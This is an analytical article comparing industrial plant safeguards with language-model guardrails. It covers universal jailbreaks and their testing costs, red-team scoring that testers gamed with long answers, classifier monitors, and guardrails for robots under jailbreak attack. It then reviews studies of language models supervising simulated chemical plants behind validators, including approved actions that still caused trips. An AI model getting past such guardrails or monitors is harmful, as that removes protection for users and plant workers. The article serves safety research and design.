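A tank's level reading has to agree with its flows, so a balance check can expose a drifting gauge without any examples of drifting gauges. Language-model guardrails have no equivalent check because no comparable law connects the sentences of a request. Attacks on a plant also have a natural size limit, such as a gauge error of at most 0.3 m, but there is no clear way to measure the size of a change in wording. A proof that covers every attack within a limit therefore has no obvious counterpart for text.

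Deciding whether text is harmful requires a judge, which attackers can also exploit. Sharma and colleagues scored answers by counting how many expected details they contained. Their most successful testers mostly exploited this scoring method, for example by eliciting very long answers that scored well but weren't very useful. A physical failure such as a tank overflow doesn't require this kind of judgement. However, people can revise a written rule for judging text quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that reads the developer's policy each time it runs, so developers can change the policy without retraining the classifier, much as operators change a setpoint.

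Plants can't always be described by simple equations either. The facility managers in the cooling trials struggled to write down limits they had always recognised by eye. But a language model's output can be easy to check when it is a number, such as a payment or a proposed plant setpoint.

The two kinds of evidence also fail for different reasons. A barrier filter's proof holds for every disturbance it covers, as long as the gauge and the process model are correct. Measuring a classifier's success rate requires no model of the world, but the result describes only the attackers who took part in the test. One failure in 198,000 attempts also can't be converted into a rate per hour like HSE's, because attackers repeat whatever works and tell one another about it, whereas a gauge sticking in one plant does not make gauges elsewhere more likely to stick.

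Causing harm through text may also require many successes, whereas one undetected error can be enough in a plant. Sharma and colleagues suggest a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous project. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets every answer for a ten-step project about 0.6% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic because a universal jailbreak makes the steps succeed together, which is why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

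### When stopping is safe

A chatbot that wrongly refuses a question wastes a little of someone's time. Wrongly stopping a long-running agent can also be only a minor disruption. OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Because such mistakes do little harm, developers can accept guardrails that often raise false alarms, as the first stage of a two-stage classifier does by design.

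Stopping a plant loses production and may create a new hazard. The tank runs dry if its inlet stays closed, which could damage a pump downstream. A reactor may need cooling long after its feed has stopped. A check as accurate as Anthropic's, wrong 0.05% of the time, would still stop the tank needlessly about 22 times a month if it ran once a minute.

Language models that act in the world are becoming more like plant controllers, because refusing to act may not be safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a model steering a car towards an obstacle cannot make itself safe by declining to answer. They applied the idea of a safety filter to language-model agents. Using RL in a simulator, they trained a small language model to predict whether the agent's next action would make an accident unavoidable and, if so, to replace it.

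In a simulated driving task, a guardrail that could only stop the agent produced the fewest crashes, but only because it ended runs before the car crashed. The car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. Adding a recovery policy to the same detector barely helped, because the detector looked only one step ahead and raised the alarm too late for the car to steer away. The tank's slow inlet valve caused the same problem for a one-step check. The guardrail that learned detection and recovery together had the highest success rate with all three agents it guarded.

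It was still unreliable. When it drove by itself, it crashed or left the road in 19% of runs, and it recognised only 56% of the actions from which it would fail to recover. In a simulated shopping task that required keeping a basket under $50, it succeeded in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o, a general model with no special training. Pandya and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that reliably reports whether harm occurred, and for many agents no such simulator exists.

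### Does industry lag behind?

The published record suggests that industrial models have fallen behind language models in adversarial data and testing. Mistral, a French AI company, trained one small guardrail model on about 54.1 million examples, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. The AI Security Institute reports that one exercise with the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. By contrast, Essinger and colleagues had seven confirmed sticking valves. The published accounts of working plants do not mention adversarial training, though companies may do more than they publish.

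Independent protection, by contrast, came first in industrial plants, which have long had independent trips and standards for how often these may fail. Language-model developers are now building similar safeguards and standards. OpenAI requires a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before agents can run in its research systems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling such cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks by severity and likelihood, much as engineers rate hazards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the group is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

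Industrial controllers lag behind language models in adversarial testing, but not in guardrails generally. The quality of guardrails varies in both fields. Two of the four models in the FAR.AI test had universal jailbreaks that cost less than $300 to find, so a plant with a well-tested interlock is ahead of some leading language models. A public chatbot faces hostile users every day, while a distillation column mostly faces dirty sensors and worn valves. It would be a mistake for a plant to copy the scale of language-model testing before dealing with these ordinary faults.

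### What each field could borrow

The easiest practice for industry to borrow is paying people to attack the system. A company could run its controller and guardrails on a simulated plant, let outsiders falsify a limited set of sensors, and pay anyone who overflows a tank without raising an alarm. People notice weaknesses that a gradient search misses, such as a valve left in manual mode after maintenance. Industry would also benefit from a shared test. FAR.AI could compare the four models because it tested them all against the same attacks, whereas vendors of learned controllers mostly report results from their own sites.

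Two-stage screening should also transfer well. The tank's balance check could run every minute, and a detailed simulation could start only when the result looked suspicious. The check could then be sensitive without stopping the plant at every false alarm, provided the simulation finished in time.

Language-model developers could do more to plan for what happens after an alarm, as industry does. Sending a doubtful request to a less capable model, as Anthropic now does, resembles switching to a fallback controller. An agent halfway through moving a company's files needs a similar fallback, since stopping there could leave two incomplete copies. Developers could also adopt the rule that a protection counts only if it fails independently of the others. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier make less similar errors than two classifiers do, which is a reason to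 combine them. But both learned from the same kind of examples, and under Japan's guideline for plants, two learned models would not count as independent protection.

Some techniques do not transfer between industrial controllers and language models. A barrier function requires a numerical measure of the distance to harm. The shopping agent had one, the budget minus the price of the basket, but no formula gives the distance between a chemistry lesson and help with a weapon. Blocking on suspicion, as language-model guardrails do, is a poor default for a plant that cannot safely stop. A plant also cannot learn from hundreds of thousands of live attacks, because a guardrail failure can cause a physical spill, so the attacks have to be run in a simulator.

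## A language model supervising a chemical process through a checked interface

A language model can also run part of a plant within industrial guardrails. In August 2026, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* reported a detailed test of this. Its sole author, Khalid Alhazmi, works for the chemical company SABIC. He had a general-purpose reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, supervise the ordinary control loops of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The model had no training for the task. When the control loops couldn't handle a problem, it had to do the operators' usual job of working out what had gone wrong and correcting it before an interlock stopped the plant.

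### What the model receives and what it may do

Software converts the last four hours of measurements into a summary. This lists the active alarms, the margin to each safety limit and the time left at the current trend. It also points out valves at the end of their range and instruments that disagree, and predicts what will happen if nobody acts. The model replies with one of twelve diagnoses and one action:

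- change one of nine setpoints, within a permitted range;
- switch on one of two sets of extra control loops, either the composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, or the override loops, which cut production as a limit approaches;
- run one of four prepared procedures, such as a 25% production cut;
- do nothing;
- shut the plant down in an orderly way.

The model cannot move a valve directly, however badly it reasons, because no action on the list does so. Engineers call this a bounded action interface.

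A separate program, the validator, then checks the proposal. Its fixed checks reject an action that is not on the list, is out of range, changes a setpoint too far or too soon after the last change, or exceeds the run's allowance of actions. For setpoint changes and extra loops, the validator also simulates the next six hours twice, with the action and without it. Let $t_a$ be the predicted time of an interlock trip with the action and $t_0$ the time without it, with either counted as infinite if the simulation predicts no trip. The action can pass only if

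$$t_a \ge t_0 - 0.1\ \text{hours}$$

The action must also not reduce the pressure and temperature margins much more than doing nothing would. These rules compare the action with inaction, which makes sense in an emergency, when every option may break a limit. But approval does not mean the plant will be safe. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) sets a stricter test for retuning machines that handle continuous rolls of material. A change must respect every limit and improve control in simulation.

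If the validator rejects a proposal, the model receives the reasons and may revise it once.

### From alarm to action

Alhazmi describes one decision in detail. A disturbance had changed the composition of the reactants, and the pressure in the reactor was rising.

1. At 2.9 hours, the reactor pressure alarm sounded, and the software called the model for the first of at most 12 times.
2. The model read the summary and used a simulator to try out one option, switching on the composition trims.
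3. It returned a diagnosis and proposed that action.
4. The validator ran its fixed checks, then compared six simulated hours with the trims and without them.
5. The trims came on at 2.95 hours, three minutes after the alarm. The three minutes were a fixed allowance for the time a decision takes.

With basic control alone, this disturbance trips the plant at about six hours. In the run that Alhazmi plots in full, the model switched on the trims, then cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the plant stayed within its limits for all 48 hours.

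### Results over 39 runs

The test had 13 scenarios, each run with three different patterns of measurement noise. In five scenarios, basic control is enough by itself, so the right response is to do nothing. In another five, basic control alone always ends in a trip. In the remaining three, it stays within the safety limits but cannot deliver a requested change in the product mix.

| Controller | Runs within limits (of 39) | Runs with a correct diagnosis | Actions per run | Model cost per run |
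|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – | – | – |
| Engineered reference controller | 39 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 85% | 2.5 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82% | 2.8 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | 3.6 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | 1.9 | $0.07 |

The reference controller is basic control with both sets of extra loops on from the start. The cheapest model kept the plant within limits as often as the most expensive one, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

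The diagnosis scoring is lenient, because a run counts as correct if any of the model's diagnoses in it was right. The model's final diagnosis was right less often. Even if the runs are all independent, success in all 39 is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7% per run, at 95% confidence.

The extra safety margin also reduced production. In the runs where basic control trips, Sonnet 5 at high effort kept the average peak pressure at 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 kPa for the reference controller and a limit of 3,000 kPa. It gained those 23 kPa by running one of the reactant feeds about 19% lower.

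One failure did not appear in the count of runs within limits. When the plant had to reduce the share of one product from 54% to 40%, with no other disturbance, the model did nothing in all three runs, and the product mix stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary had given the target and the measurement side by side, but not the gap between them. Once Alhazmi added the gap, the model corrected the mix every time, to within 0.2 points on average. A plant using this design would therefore have to test the summary as carefully as the model.

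### How much the checks contributed

For Sonnet 5 at high effort, the validator did not change the number of safe runs. It rejected three proposals, all at or just past a fixed limit, and its simulation check never blocked a proposal. Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs without the simulation check, then without the validator. The plant stayed within its limits in every run both times, including the three in which the previously rejected proposals took effect.

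This doesn't show that a model can safely operate without restrictions. The list of permitted actions stayed in place throughout, and the model could still try out actions in the simulator. Alhazmi also removed the validator only for this configuration. The validator had rejected 27 of GLM-5.2's proposals, and nobody knows what those would have done.

A fixed table of rules also kept the plant within its limits, so the model's reasoning was not essential for safety either. Alhazmi wrote the rules, such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical and switching on the extra loops when alarms persist, and tested them with the same summary, interface and validator. Most of the safety in this test therefore seems to have come from the extra loops and procedures that engineers had already designed, which any reasonable supervisor could use.

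The model identified the fault in all 15 runs where basic control trips, while the rule table identified it in only two. Identifying the fault could be valuable in a real plant, because the extra loops only compensate for it and somebody still has to repair it. It might also matter for safety in a situation that no prepared loop or procedure can handle, but the test included no such situation.

### Three trips that the validator allowed

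Three of the 156 runs with a model ended in a trip, and the validator had approved every action that led to them.

- Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a composition problem for a sticking valve and switched on the override loops. The level in one vessel, the stripper, rose to its limit after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model diagnosed the same case correctly and kept the plant running.
- GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and the stripper drained to its lower limit after 16.5 hours.
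- In another run, GLM-5.2 made the right diagnosis, then changed it to a loss of feed that had not happened. Its later corrections overfilled the stripper.

In the second case, basic control would have managed without help, so adding the model caused the shutdown. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action, and only this run tripped.

The validator missed these failures because it checks one action at a time, and each action looked acceptable. Its simulator also lacks the true disturbance value, so it can predict a safe outcome that the plant will not produce.

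### What happens when the readings are wrong

Alhazmi used only the disturbances built into the simulation and injected no sensor or actuator faults, so the study provides little evidence about how the system handles the bad input that plants encounter most often. The summary compares related instruments, which might expose a drifting gauge, but Alhazmi did not test this.

A false reading could corrupt the validator's check as well as the model's proposal, because the validator's simulation starts from the measured state. Suppose the example tank's gauge reads 0.3 m low and a model proposes raising the target from 2.5 m to 2.8 m. The validator approves because the simulated level settles at 2.8 m, below the 3.0 m limit, but the true level settles at 3.1 m. Alhazmi's simulated interlocks, which do not rely on the gauges, would still catch such an error.

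The study also covers only one simulated process and does not compare the system with human operators. Alhazmi's employer could benefit from the technology, though Alhazmi declares no competing interests and has published the code.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a reactor and distillation column that make acetone. In five of its 20 scenarios, a pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. A control loop that holds this reading at its normal 3.0 bar would let the true pressure rise towards 4.2 bar, past the first interlock at 4.0 bar. But the interlocks and the simulation that checks proposals both use the true state, which would not be available in a real plant.

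### When checks help and when they don't

Vyas and Mercangöz used 500 runs to compare five ways of approving a model's commands. The simulation check resembles Alhazmi's. The written rules require the model to cite measured evidence, name the hazard and follow operating procedures. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopped. When no model intervened, 18 did.

| Model | No check | Second opinion from the same model | Simulation | Written rules | Rules and simulation |
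|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

All of these are small models. Each cell has only one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. The checks clearly helped Llama, the smallest of the three downloadable models, and GPT-5 nano when it could intervene every five minutes. A second opinion from the same model was not an adequate substitute for the checks, and in two rows it coincided with more stops than no check.

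Without a simulation check, GPT-5 nano responded to a leaking drum by lowering the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no language model. With the check, the system cut production instead, and the plant kept running.

The written rules may have helped Llama by improving its proposals rather than by blocking bad ones. When a single pump failed, the unchecked model did nothing, but the model under the rules started the spare within two and a half minutes. Having to fill in a structured record may have prompted it to act.

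Checking a proposed action cannot help if none of the permitted actions is adequate. In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single permitted action kept the plant within its limits. In such cases the system needs to hand over control. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) passes control to a conservative fallback policy or a person after a set number of failed proposals. *From Detection to Action* (2026) passes it to the safety system if no safe plan is found in time.

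### A drift made of acceptable steps

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a language model that chooses purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a gate simulates the next 30 minutes and checks nine limits. If the proposal fails, the gate uses the last target it accepted.

After some disturbances, the model began to adopt the column's current, drifting purity as its new target. In the tank, this would be like raising the target to 2.6 m because the level had reached 2.6 m, then to 2.7 m when it reached 2.7 m. Each step passes the check. By the time the gate rejects a target, the last accepted target has already drifted, so the gate stops the drift without undoing it. The gate also blocked the model's attempt to return to the original purity. Still, in the worst-affected case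 it reduced the accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. A one-line change to the model's instructions kept it from adopting the drifting purity as its target in all ten runs that tested the change.

The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, but only 318 of those blocks replaced an off-target proposal. Another 221 replaced the correct target with itself, and 51 ended the run because there was no earlier target to fall back on. The main cause was a design mistake. Engineers need to leave room between a target and a limit, but here the required purity of 99% was also the upper safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, this stopped all 50 runs at the first decision.

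Without the gate, the model had about a third of MPC's error when bringing the column to its target from unusual conditions, but roughly ten times MPC's error when correcting ordinary disturbances. Rosenthal therefore recommends MPC as the default and a language model only where the plant needs new targets.

### Tests on real equipment

Most tests with real hardware so far have been in laboratories. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let Claude models write the recipes for a machine that builds mirrors from layers a few nanometres thick. The control software enforced the models' permissions and the machine's interlocks, and the models could not alter the measurements used to check their work. The error in the layer spacing fell from 20% to 2.26% after one round of measurement and to 0.79% after a second. The limit was 3%.

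Permissions and interlocks did not make the interface reliable. Penkov and colleagues found 16 ways it could fail. In one, the software accepted a command to a power supply and then discarded it without warning, so the supply stayed off. A successful reply meant only that the software had accepted the command, so the agent had to check the equipment after each command. The researchers did not test their protections against deliberate attack.

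Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, gave a model more freedom by letting it write its own programs for a physics experiment with trapped ions. Each program first runs in a simulator, where the system checks every operation against the limits for that device, and a person must approve sensitive actions. The model has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms. If a program's actions depend on measurements, the simulator can follow only one of its possible paths, so the check does not cover the others. The researchers also found limits to the system's protection when they attacked it themselves. The system seems to interfere little with ordinary work. Penkov and colleagues report that it approved all 631 legitimate programs in one test.

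Simple fixed limits work the same way whichever model sends the command. *APEXA* (2026) puts five such checks, including limits on speed and travel, between a model and the motors at an X-ray research facility. It tested four leading models on a simulated motor controller and reports 0 out of 200, which apparently means that no unsafe command got through.

Robots need guardrails that also take their surroundings into account. The guardrail in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) uses a trusted language model to apply general safety rules to the robot's current surroundings, then uses formal logic to correct plans that break those rules. In simulated and real tests with jailbreak attacks, it cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from over 92% to below 3%. A rate of 3% would still be far too high for a plant's last line of protection.

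### Official advice and the operator's role

For AI in general, CISA and its partner agencies advise keeping a person involved in active control. They are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants because they can produce plausible but false information. Alhazmi argues that the Tennessee Eastman results contradict the view that language models are too unpredictable to rely on in or above a safety-critical loop.

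The results show that current models can make good supervisory decisions in a demanding simulation, but they are a weak reason to set the advice aside, because a rule table kept the plant just as safe, no run included a false reading, and approved actions still caused three trips. Alhazmi's design addresses part of the agencies' concern, since the model works below the interlocks and cannot change them.

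Keeping a person involved would often have little downside. In the case Alhazmi describes, the alarm came about three hours before the plant would have tripped, leaving enough time for an operator to read the diagnosis and approve the action.

Some faults leave much less time. In the acetone plant, the failure of one pump stops production in under seven minutes. The simulation's clock paused while the models worked, but the slowest combination of model and check averaged nearly that long per decision. An operator might also be too slow. For a fault this fast and well understood, a fixed rule that starts the spare pump automatically is better than relying on a model or an operator.
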